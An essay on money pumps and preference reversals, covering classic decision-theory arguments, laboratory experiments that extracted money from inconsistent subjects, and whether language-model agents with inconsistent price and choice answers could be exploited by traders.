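# Can the Inconsistent Preferences of AI Agents Be Exploited for Money?

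## How conflicting preferences can cost an agent money

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent making it, that leaves the agent where it began but with less money. Economists and philosophers have discussed money pumps since the 1950s, mostly to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The argument now has practical consequences because people hand tasks to language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, list negotiation and advice on household saving among these tasks. They point out that a model whose choices ran in a circle would let a counterparty draw money from its principal, the person or firm that the model acts for and that bears its losses. People also express conflicting preferences, which psychologists have documented since the late 1960s, but it is much less clear how much money anyone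 can extract from them.

### Preferences and how to ask for them

A preference is a comparison. An agent that prefers tea to coffee will choose tea when both are offered on the same terms. Researchers can't observe a preference directly, so they have to infer it through a procedure called elicitation. They can ask the agent to choose between the two drinks, rate each out of ten, or name a price. This can be a buying price (the most the agent would pay for an item) or a selling price (the least it would accept to give the item up).

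Theories of rational choice assume that a person's preferences don't depend on how they are measured. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) call this assumption procedure invariance. It implies that someone who prefers A to B should also put a higher cash value on A, but people often don't. The standard test uses two gambles with about the same average payoff, such as a 90 percent chance of $10 (a P-bet, with a high chance of a modest prize) and a 10 percent chance of $90 (a $-bet, with a low chance of a large one). Someone who chooses the P-bet but names a higher price for the $-bet has shown a preference reversal.

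Wording can also make preferences inconsistent, even when the procedure stays fixed. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe a study of two treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment, and others read the same figures stated as how many die. Among those who read about survival, 18 percent preferred radiation therapy, compared with 44 percent of those who read about deaths. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. A framing effect is a change in preference caused by describing the same options differently.

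Results like these led Slovic (1995) to ask, in *The construction of preference*, in what sense preferences exist at all if different procedures rank the same options differently.

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an innocent-looking way to violate it. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference that a single extra lump of sugar makes and, when two cups taste alike, prefers the one with less sugar. This drinker therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three. But they also have a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump and three, so they prefer three to one, which makes their preferences cyclic.

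Expected utility theory also requires an agent to rank risky options by their expected utility. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and an option's expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the dollar amount. A coin flip for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of $25 for certain. This agent would sell the coin flip for anything above $25, although the flip pays $50 on average.

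An agent's preferences over gambles with finitely many outcomes take this form if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one option in every pair or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability, however small, makes them negligible. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent, as are probabilities that obey the laws of probability.

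### The textbook money pump

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955. In their example, a Mr. S. is choosing between three academic posts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 in pay matters more to him than the higher rank.

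In Gustafsson's retelling the candidate already holds contract A, and a dean who knows these preferences charges $20 a swap:

1. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20. The candidate prefers C to A and pays.
2. The dean offers B in exchange for C and $20. The candidate prefers B to C and pays.
3. The dean offers A in exchange for B and $20. The candidate prefers A to B and pays.

The candidate is back at contract A, $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. The fee only has to be small enough not to reverse any of the candidate's preferences. The candidate must prefer C with $20 less to A, B with $40 less to C with $20 less, and A with $60 less to B with $40 less.

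An obvious reply is that the candidate should look ahead. If he knows that exactly three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the trading, he can reason backwards from the last one. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him with A and less money. He prefers keeping C to that, so he will refuse the second swap. He therefore accepts the first swap, because he would rather have C and be $20 poorer than keep A. The pump stops after that one trade, which he has no reason to regret.

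Foresight doesn't always protect the agent, though. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, considers a trader who repeats an offer after a refusal, for three offers in all. The agent can predict that it will accept the last offer, whatever it is. At every earlier point, accepting therefore leaves it one step further round the circle than refusing would, and it always prefers to be one step further round. It accepts all three offers and loses all three fees, knowing that it will. In a version by Gustafsson, the agent pays to keep what it already has. The trader first offers to let it keep A for a small fee. If the agent declines, the trader will offer B, and if it declines that too, C. At the end the agent would take C over A, so refusing B would mean getting C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A less a small fee, and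 the agent pays the fee.

Rabinowicz argues that these agents all decide on each offer separately. An agent competent at arithmetic that chose among whole packages of trades would see that refusing every trade beats accepting every trade. Tversky and Kahneman show that people readily fail to add up a package. They asked 150 respondents to make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of the respondents, 73 percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3 percent chose, gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When respondents saw the two pairs already added up,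 they always chose the better one.

The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent might give one horse a 40 percent chance of winning and another 30 percent, but put the chance that either wins at 60 percent. It will pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 if the first horse wins and $30 for the same bet on the second, then sell for $60 a bet that pays $100 if either wins, so it loses $10 whichever horse wins.

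### Two consistent halves that disagree

The pump on Mr. S. uses only choices between two contracts, and those choices alone show the inconsistency. In a preference reversal, the agent's choices put the options in a different order from its prices, though each can be consistent on its own. Prices are always transitive because they are numbers. If A has a higher price than B and B has a higher price than C, then A has a higher price than C. The agent's choices may be transitive too, so a test that uses only choices or only prices will not find the conflict between them.

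The four axioms don't mention invariance either. They apply to a preference relation, not to the way someone finds out what those preferences are. Tversky and Kahneman observe that invariance is so basic that theorists tacitly assume it when they describe the options, instead of stating it as an axiom to test. In the investment choices that Buchanan and Foster gave to twelve language models, the models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

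Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) test for both kinds of inconsistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They study software that asks a language model what a user would pay for things and then acts on the answers. One test uses a single type of question. The model compares offer A with B directly, then A with M and M with B, and the two steps should add up to the direct comparison. Another test compares answers across two types of question. If the model says the user would pay at most $420 for a nonstop flight and $300 for a flight with a stop, it should answer $120 when asked what price difference would make the user indifferent between them. Across six models, the persistent disagreements were mainly between the two types of question.

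Suppose that the answer to the direct question is $60 instead, that the tickets are transferable, and that the agent will trade at any price it has named. A trader sells it the nonstop ticket for $420, takes that ticket back in exchange for the one-stop ticket and $60, and then buys back the one-stop ticket for $300. The agent ends up with no ticket and $60 less than it started with. The trader used the agent's prices for the first and last trades and its direct comparison for the swap. If the trader had used only prices, the agent would have bought and sold each ticket for the same amount and broken even. In *Preference Reversal*, a set of teaching slides, Gray outlines the same sequence for gambles, with a purchase at a price, a swap by choice, and a sale at a price.

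Whether a trader can exploit a conflict also depends on its direction. An agent that would pay at most $4 for a mug but sell it for no less than $7 values the same mug inconsistently, but no trader can profit from the gap. The agent just trades rarely. If it would instead pay $7 and sell for $4, a trader could buy the mug from it and sell it back repeatedly, and the agent would lose $3 each time.

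### From contradictory answers to lost money

An agent is exploitable in principle if its stated answers imply that it would accept a losing series of trades. It has been exploited in practice only if someone offered it the trades and it lost something by accepting them. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who was not troubled that an agent could be exploitable without ever being exploited. He said that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that anyone who meets one can refuse to deal. Lewis thought the Dutch book mattered because it exposes two contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction, which is irrational even if the agent never loses money.

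That is a reasonable position on rationality, but whether an agent will lose money depends mostly on how many people try to exploit it. Inconsistent preferences don't always make an agent exploitable, even in principle. In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) prove that behavior which meets none of the standard consistency conditions can still be invulnerable to money pumps.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also both require that the trader know no more than the agent, since losing to a better-informed opponent is no sign of irrationality. Markets impose no such limit, and a real trader can query a model ten thousand times before making the first offer. Other obstacles are harder for the trader to overcome. A conflict between two formats can cost an agent money only if the following conditions hold:

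1. The trader can reach both formats. In the systems that Ford and colleagues describe, the user's own software puts the questions to the model. A seller on the other side may see nothing but a yes or a no to a listed price.

2. The answers bind the agent to trade. Naming $420 in reply to a survey question costs nothing. The agent needs a budget and the authority to spend it, and the trader needs some way of holding it to its figures.

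3. The agent does not notice or remember. Mr. S. may catch on after two swaps and keep his wallet shut. The usual formalism has no room for this, as a contributor to the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* complains, because preferences in it depend on the two options at hand and on no history. For people that is unrealistic. For a language model it can be literally true: a stateless call, a query that carries no memory of earlier queries, makes the third swap look like the first. A developer can repair this with a ledger of past trades, provided that something in the system reads the ledger before it agrees to the next one.

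4. The conflict is systematic, or the trader can ask again. Ford and colleagues split each answer into the figure that a single consistent set of values would give, a persistent discrepancy, and noise that averages out over repeated calls. A trader can plan around a persistent discrepancy. Noise is no use to someone who gets one binding quote, since the error is as likely to favor the agent. It becomes useful if the trader may ask twenty times and hold the agent to its highest buying price and its lowest selling price.

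5. The gain exceeds the cost of finding it. No fee can be larger than the strength of the preference it exploits, and many inconsistencies sit where preferences are weakest. Buchanan and Foster find that the instability in their models' choices becomes visible only near indifference, where there is little to charge for. Repetition can make up for thin margins, but not every pump repeats. The forum post *Money pumping* separates strong pumps, which leave the agent exactly where it started and ready for another round, from weak ones, which pay once for each new situation.

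People who reason about very capable AI agents often treat them as expected utility maximizers, which pursue one fixed set of values however a question is put to them. One common defense of this assumption is that an agent with incoherent preferences will lose money to exploitation, so it will correct itself, its developers will correct it, or more coherent competitors will replace it. Tversky and Kahneman addressed the same reasoning about people in 1986. They granted that learning and selection improve decisions, but noted that learning requires accurate and immediate feedback, and that anyone who expects experience to remove a particular flaw has to show that it does. For AI agents, that would have to start with evidence of actual losses. If the conditions for a working money pump rarely occur together, an agent faces little pressure to become coherent, and it could become much more capable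 while still favoring one option when asked to choose and another when asked for prices.

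## A gambler's contradictory answers and a money pump played in an interview

In the 1960s, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute noticed that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the probabilities, while the prices they named mostly followed the size of the prizes. If that was right, some pairs of bets should produce preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested such pairs in three experiments. One pair offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 or a 33 percent chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

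### Students, gamblers and economists

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked a bet from each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the second, 66 students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. Both groups only imagined the gambling. In the third, 14 students came in one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel for points, and exchanged the points for between 80 cents and $8.

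Because the payoffs were real, Lichtenstein and Slovic needed a way to get honest prices, and they borrowed one from the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The student names a selling price for the bet, and a spin of the wheel then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet for the amount offered. If it is lower, the student plays the bet. The stated price determines whether the student sells but not how much the buyer pays, so a student can't do better than to name exactly what the bet is worth to them. Students answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one, which was binding.

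| Experiment | Prices | Payoffs | Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Second | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Third | Selling | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The table gives shares of all pairs. Among the P-bet choices alone, 83 percent conflicted with the prices in the first experiment and 56 percent in the third. The students in the first experiment also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and they felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted. In the research review *Preference Reversal*, Braga (2003) argues that the gap between the last two columns is what needs explaining, since carelessness alone would produce some reversals in both directions.

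Students playing for pocket money might not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and the players' own money. A complete game took one to four hours. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including seven who worked as dealers in the city. They chose the P-bet 229 times and later priced the $-bet higher in 81 percent of those cases. When they had chosen the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher only 10 percent of the time.

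Economists doubted the finding. Braga recounts that David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit it as it applied to economics. They gave one group of subjects a flat $7 and let another group play one of its decisions, drawn at random, for real money. The prices conflicted with 56 percent of P-bet choices without incentives and 70 percent with them. Grether and Plott also suspected that the words "selling price" prompted subjects to haggle, so they asked instead for the exact sum that would leave the subject indifferent. This made little difference.

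None of these researchers used the conflicting answers to take money from anyone, although others later did. But one acted out the trades with a subject.

### The interview

Of the 14 students who played for real, 11 had chosen a P-bet and priced the $-bet higher at least once. The experimenters interviewed all 11 and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a money pump would work on them, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic released an edited transcript of one half-hour interview, in which Sarah Lichtenstein questioned a male college student.

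Bet A, the $-bet, gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B, the P-bet, gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. He had chosen B all three times. His prices for A had been 500, 650 and finally 550, and his price for B was 400 every time. When Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict he found it "kind of strange" but had no qualms about it, and he doubted that she could persuade him it was irrational. So she proposed some trades:

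1. He pays her 550 points for bet A.
2. He hands back A in exchange for B, which he would rather play.
3. She buys B from him for 401 points, one more than he had asked.

He now has neither bet and is 149 points down, and she could repeat the same trades. He noticed the problem right after the swap, before she made an offer for B, when he said "I'm losing money". At the end he laughed and asked how many times they were going to go through this. The trades were hypothetical, so he didn't actually lose anything.

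He then agreed that he might change something. He would keep his price of 400 for B, so he would have to change either his price of 550 for A or his choice of B. Lichtenstein worked out that if he changed only the price of A, he would have to lower it to 399 or less. He balked, because he wouldn't part with A for 399 points and would be lowering the price only to make himself "look rational". She asked whether he could honestly be happier playing A than B. He said he couldn't, because B made him "a sure winner". Each of the three answers seemed right to him on its own, and he never decided which to give up. Lichtenstein stopped there, saying she had pushed him as far as she knew how "short of actually insulting you".

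### Which prices the pump needs

On average, bet A pays 385 points and bet B pays 386. The student's whole loss comes from the first trade, where he pays 550 points for bet A, about 165 more than its average payout. He gains one point by swapping bet A for bet B and another 15 by selling bet B for 401 points, which is more than bet B can ever pay.

But the 550 was a selling price. In the experiment he had said he would give up A for 550 points, and had never said he would pay that much to get it. Lichtenstein turned it into a buying price in her opening question, when she suggested that if A was worth 550 to him, he ought to be willing to give her 550 for it, and he agreed that this was reasonable. His later objection to parting with A for 399 suggests that he still thought of 550 as a selling price.

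The distinction decides whether the pump works. The trader collects at most the agent's buying price for the $-bet and has to pay at least its selling price for the P-bet. The swap in between brings in nothing. The profit per round is therefore at most

buying price of the $-bet − selling price of the P-bet,

and the pump runs only if this is positive. An experiment with selling prices compares the selling prices of the two bets, and one with buying prices compares their buying prices. Neither makes the comparison that the trader needs, and people usually ask more for a bet than they would pay for it. Suppose the student would sell A for 550 points but pay no more than 380 for it. He still shows a preference reversal in his selling prices, yet a trader who sold him A for 380, swapped it and bought B for 400 would lose 20 points a round.

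In the 1971 experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that selling prices averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payoff for $-bets and 7 cents below it for P-bets. If the students would both buy and sell at these prices, the margin would be $3.63 a round. But buying prices for $-bets averaged 4 cents below the average payoff, which would reduce the margin to 3 cents. This is a rough comparison, since the figures come from different students and partly different bets, but it suggests that most of the apparent profit came from treating selling prices for $-bets as prices the students would pay.

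An inflated selling price makes its owner turn down good offers. If someone had offered the student 450 points for A, he would have refused and kept a bet worth 385 on average. But a trader can't repeatedly collect the points he missed out on.

With buying prices, a reversal is not necessarily a mistake. Paying for a bet lowers the buyer's final sum under every outcome, so a buyer compares different sums from someone choosing between two free bets. As Lichtenstein and Slovic note, an expected utility maximizer could choose the P-bet and still offer more for the $-bet, and such an agent is immune to money pumps. Expected utility theory rules out reversals only with selling prices, where they were most common.

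Half the bets in the casino game were unfavorable, and players named the most they would pay the dealer to be rid of each one. These prices came closer to what a trader would want, because the inflated figure was an amount the player would pay. When players had chosen the $-bet from a losing pair, they would still pay more to escape it than to escape the P-bet in 76 percent of cases. To pump such a player, a trader would pay them to accept the losing P-bet, swap it for the losing $-bet, and charge them to take that away. The trader profits if the player demands less to accept the P-bet than they would pay to escape the $-bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic had no reason to ask how much players would demand, so the profit is unknown.

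### Biased prices or circular preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the contradiction to the way people set a price. They start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. That hardly affects the price of a P-bet, where the odds call for only a small adjustment, but it leaves the price of a $-bet much too high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The general idea, which psychologists call scale compatibility, is that a feature of an option weighs more when the answer has to be in the same units.

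The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the ratio of the two prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of students who priced the $-bet higher and practically none with the number who chose the P-bet. The difference between the possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with choices but did not affect the prices of the two bets differently. One student in the third experiment defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking of the odds.

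The prices may also be accurate and the preferences circular. Suppose someone prefers the $-bet to a sure £8, £8 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. This person will price the $-bet above £8 and the P-bet below it, but choose the P-bet, without making any error. Regret theory, in which people care about how an option compares with the one they turned down, allows such cycles.

Researchers can look for circular preferences by offering people a sure sum that lies between their prices for the two bets, as Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman did in a study published in 1990. According to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017), the 1990 study attributed perhaps 5 to 10 percent of preference reversals to cycles and most of the rest to overpricing of the $-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna were wary of that estimate because a few preset sums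 can miss the range in which a person's preferences are circular. The payment scheme also rewarded subjects only for putting the bets in the right order, so they had little reason to price each bet accurately.

Their own experiment therefore covered the whole range. Each of 101 participants chose between a 30 percent chance of £40 (the $-bet) and sure amounts from £4 to £12, and did the same for a 70 percent chance of £15 (the P-bet). They faced each choice four times, at scattered points in the session. The typical participant's choices implied a value of about £7 for the $-bet and a little over £9 for the P-bet. This agrees with the direct choices between the two bets, in which participants took the P-bet 83 percent of the time. The choices contained very few cycles. But when the same people had to state their prices outright, they produced strong reversals of the usual kind.

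A trader who can only make yes-or-no offers can exploit circular preferences but not overpricing. A person with circular preferences would accept three offers in a row: buy the $-bet for 540 points, swap it for the P-bet, and sell the P-bet for 410. A person who only overprices the $-bet would refuse the first offer, because it is a choice between the bet and 540 sure points, and overpricing does not affect choices. To exploit overpricing, the trader has to get the agent to name a price and then hold the agent to it.

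### How much is noise?

People who answer the same question twice often answer it differently, so some reversals must be slips. The question is whether slips could account for the lopsided pattern. Let *p* be the probability that a student truly prefers the P-bet, *r* the probability that a choice misreports the true preference, and *s* the probability that the prices do. In this model, which Lichtenstein and Slovic set out in 1971, the usual reversals outnumber the opposite ones by

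(1 − 2*p*)(*r* − *s*).

So noise can produce a lopsided pattern if most people truly prefer the same bet and one of the two tasks is more error-prone. Suppose 80 percent of people truly prefer the $-bet, but people choose the wrong bet 40 percent of the time and price the wrong bet higher 5 percent of the time. Then 31 percent of pairs will show the usual reversal and 10 percent the opposite one, although nobody has an inconsistent preference. Of the P-bet choices, 70 percent will conflict with the prices, the same share that Grether and Plott found with real money. A high reversal rate is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

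Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the error model because it didn't fit their data. They solved it for *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25, and got between 0.27 and 0.32 in all three experiments. But in *Preference Reversals* (2010), Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reviewed the data accumulated since then and found that, in experiments with incentives to reveal true values, stable preferences with error fit the overall pattern as well as any model could. Payment may not be necessary. In *The "play-out" effect and preference reversals* (2012), they found that playing out the gambles was enough to make the data consistent with the error model. In *Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences*, they used a payment scheme to make subjects risk-averse or risk-loving. Reversals fell sharply and could even run the opposite way, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias toward large prizes.

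O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough reassessment in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They collected 323 earlier experiments and worked out which combinations of choices and prices stable preferences could produce if the two tasks were noisy to different degrees. Even on their strictest assumptions, only about 20 percent of the experiments fell clearly outside that range, but the test is weak, so this doesn't show that noise explains the results. With richer data, in which the same people had given both choices and valuations, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 percent of 84 groupings, assuming normally distributed tastes and errors. The departures had no consistent direction. In decisions between two simple gambles, as in a preference reversal, people looked more cautious in their choices than in their valuations about as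 often as they looked less cautious.

If the agent's inconsistency is only noise, the trader can do little more than keep proposing the one swap that would hurt the agent and wait for the agent to accept it by mistake.

Noise can also push prices in a predictable direction. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, start from the idea that some bets are harder than others to compare with cash. Their subjects price a bet by going down a list of sure amounts and marking where they would switch from the bet to the money. The less sure they are, the more they drift toward the middle of the list. A 19 percent chance of $23.50 pays about $4.47 on average. Sensible prices for it run from zero to $23.50, so uncertainty pulls the price up toward $11.75. A 94 percent chance of $4.75 has the same average payoff but is nearly cash already, and any drift toward the middle of its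 range, just under $2.40, lowers the price.

They tested this on 151 people by changing the units in which subjects valued the bets. When subjects chose directly they favored the low-risk bets, and when they priced the bets in cash they valued the high-risk ones more, as usual. Another group stated what chance of winning $24 would be just as good as each bet. These subjects valued the low-risk bets more, as in the choices. Medians showed the same switch as averages. This counts against models in which errors simply scatter around a true value, because those models require the median price to agree with the majority choice. Subjects also reported 56 percent more uncertainty about the high-risk bets than about the low-risk ones when they priced them in cash, but less when they answered in probabilities.

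Overpricing of this kind is systematic, and a trader may be able to exploit it without asking the agent to name a price. Every line on Shubatt and Yang's lists was a choice between a bet and a sum of money. When Loomes and Pogrebna scattered such choices through a session, the inflated values mostly vanished. A trader who could show the agent a whole list of cash prices would have a better chance of eliciting inflated values than one who made a single offer, but would still have to find an agent willing to buy at the inflated price.

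## Laboratory experiments that took money from inconsistent subjects

An experimenter can get around this difficulty by having subjects agree beforehand to buy or sell at any price they name. The experimenter can then sell them the $-bet at their inflated price, even if they would not otherwise have bought it. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) used such rules in *Preference reversal and arbitrage* to run a money pump on people for real money.

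### One round of trades for every reversal

According to Braga, the design was based on Grether and Plott's experiment with real payoffs. Subjects chose a bet from each of six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and later repeated both tasks. In some groups the experimenters added arbitrage, which means trading on inconsistent prices or preferences for a riskless profit. They didn't tell these subjects about the money pump, only that the experimenter could make any transaction consistent with the subject's decisions.

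After a subject had given all eighteen answers, the experimenter ran one round of trades on every pair in which the subject had reversed. These were the trades that Lichtenstein had proposed to the student in the interview. In Braga's example, a subject with a stake of $7 chooses the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. The subject buys the $-bet for $5, swaps it for the P-bet and sells that for $3, which leaves $5 and no bet. After the trades, the subject played one of the eighteen decisions for real, and the second run began.

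As in the interview, the experimenter was using selling prices as buying prices. Berg and colleagues therefore ran further groups with another way of asking for prices, which avoided this problem. The results were basically the same, and Braga's figures combine them:

| Groups | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
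|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| With arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The price gap is the difference between a subject's prices for the two bets in a reversed pair. With arbitrage, the subject lost that amount on the pair. Multiplying the two averages gives a loss of roughly $7.90 per subject in the first run, which is more than the whole stake, and roughly $2.80 in the second.

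The figures only weakly support Braga's main conclusion, that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. The groups with and without arbitrage ended with about the same number of reversals. The number fell further in the arbitrage groups because they had started with more, before anyone had taken money from them. The price gaps shrank by similar amounts, $1.50 with arbitrage and $1.38 without. The arbitrage groups improved more on the amount of money a trader could extract, which fell by almost two thirds, compared with a little over a third in the other groups. Some of that improvement probably came from doing the task a second time.

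Announcing that the experimenter might act on the answers had no clear effect by itself. In the first run, subjects who had heard the announcement reversed more often than the others, but their gaps were smaller. Braga suggests that some of them priced the $-bets low for fear of having to buy them, which produced small reversals of the opposite kind. The published data are not enough to confirm or rule out this explanation.

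### Trading until the answers agree

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, kept almost nothing of this design except the money pump, and subjects never played the bets. The details again come from Braga. Each of 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred, and named a "fair" price for each, knowing they would have to make any transaction that followed from their answers. If the choice and the prices agreed, the subject went on to the next pair. Otherwise, the subject went through one round of losing trades for real money and answered the same questions again, repeating this until the answers agreed.

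On the first pair 29 subjects reversed, and they needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop. The later pairs show how much of the lesson they kept:

| Pair | Reversals among subjects who had not yet lost money | Reversals among subjects who had |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 of 83 | none had |
| Second | 11 of 54 | 5 of 29 |
| Third | 6 of 43 | 1 of 40 |

The share of subjects who reversed on their first attempt at a pair fell from 35 percent on the first pair to 19 percent on the second and 8 percent on the third. On the second pair, those who had lost money reversed only slightly less often than those who hadn't, 17 percent against 20 percent. On the third, only one of the 40 who had lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had answered consistently on both earlier pairs. The numbers are small, but the subjects who had lost money reversed less often on both pairs, even though their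 earlier reversals would lead one to expect the opposite.

The money pump also stopped working quickly. Twenty-nine people went through an average of 1.7 rounds each on the first pair, or about 49 rounds in total. If every round had brought in $2, as in Braga's example from the earlier experiment, the experimenters would have collected just under $100 from 83 people, and probably much less on the pairs that followed.

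### Why earlier payments had not taught the lesson

Grether and Plott had also paid their subjects according to their decisions, and the reversals persisted. In 1994 the economist Glenn Harrison suggested that this was because mistakes in such experiments cost subjects almost nothing.

Suppose a $-bet is worth $3 to a subject who prices it at $5, and the random offer is equally likely to be any amount up to $9.99. The inflated price matters only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, which happens about one time in five. The subject then turns down an offer worth $1 more than the bet on average. The expected cost of the mistake is about 20 cents, or about one cent when the subject answers, because only one of the eighteen decisions counts. If the same subject has chosen the P-bet and priced it at $3, the subject loses $2 to the money pump for certain.

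Harrison estimated the cost at 0.6 cents per decision. Braga objects that nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a subject, so Harrison could at best have calculated a minimum, and the true cost might be several times higher. In the example above, it would be four times higher if the bet were worth only $1 to the subject, but still far below the cost of a round of trades. Braga also thinks subjects probably don't notice these costs, rather than weighing them and finding them too small to bother with.

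The subjects could not have missed the money pump. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, were not surprised that people soon stop giving answers that lose them money each time they repeat a task, because the loss is unambiguous and comes within minutes of those answers. They were more interested in whether people would apply the lesson to new tasks.

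### Grizzly bears and worked examples

Chu and Chu had found that the gain in consistency carried over from one pair of gambles to the next. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether it also carried over to questions that no trader could exploit. In some of these, the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature. Loomes and colleagues, who summarize the experiment in their review, give the example of seeing a grizzly bear. Even with no market in these prizes and no arbitrage on the answers, subjects who had faced the money pump elsewhere became more consistent, mainly by lowering the value they stated for the $-bet.

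The result matters for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a landscape or a species. Officials may use these hypothetical answers to set budgets. If losing a few dollars on gambles changes what people say about bears, the amounts they give in such surveys depend partly on what they did beforehand.

The losses may not be necessary. According to the same review, Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, taught some subjects about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without taking money from them, and found the same effects. This fits the 1971 interviews, in which most of the students changed an answer without losing money. It also helps explain why the announcement in the 1985 experiment had so little effect. Those subjects heard that the experimenter might trade on their answers, but nobody walked them through a series of trades that ended in a loss.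 People seem to need to see how a money pump works more than they need to lose money to one.

Cherry and Shogren also found that after a money pump, real or hypothetical, people put lower values on gambles with a low chance of winning, even outside the usual task of choosing and pricing. So the subjects had learned to do more than check one answer against another. They had become either better at judging long odds or wary of naming high prices.

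### Would anyone make these trades freely?

These subjects were exploited in practice, since they made the trades and lost money. But they could not refuse, whereas a real trader would need their agreement at each step. Loomes and colleagues describe Chu and Chu's subjects as compelled to make the trades, and the subjects of the 1985 experiment had to act on their decisions if the experimenter wished.

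The first step is the doubtful one, since people who overprice the $-bet seldom want it at that price when they can choose. Braga gives figures from the 1990 study by Tversky and colleagues for 620 reversals in which the sure sum on offer lay between the subject's two prices. In 84 percent of these cases, the subject took the money over the $-bet despite having priced the bet higher. The payoffs were mostly imaginary, and choosing between a bet and a gift of money differs somewhat from paying for the bet. Still, someone who would rather have $4 than the bet is unlikely to pay $5 for it. Only the subjects with circular preferences, who accounted for 10 percent of the cases, might have voluntarily made every trade in the pump.

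The arbitrage experiments show that a trader can take money from people who give inconsistent answers when those answers are binding offers. Some people do make binding offers. A dealer who posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell, for example, is in much the same position as Chu and Chu's subjects. But a shopper can say what a thing is worth and still refuse to trade. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often people would accept such trades if they could turn them down.

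### True preferences or safe answers

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable, coherent preferences but have to discover them. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar task may behave erratically or show systematic biases, but with practice, feedback and sufficient incentives, their choices come to reflect their underlying preferences. The arbitrage experiments could naturally be read this way, with subjects quickly discovering their preferences by losing money to the pump.

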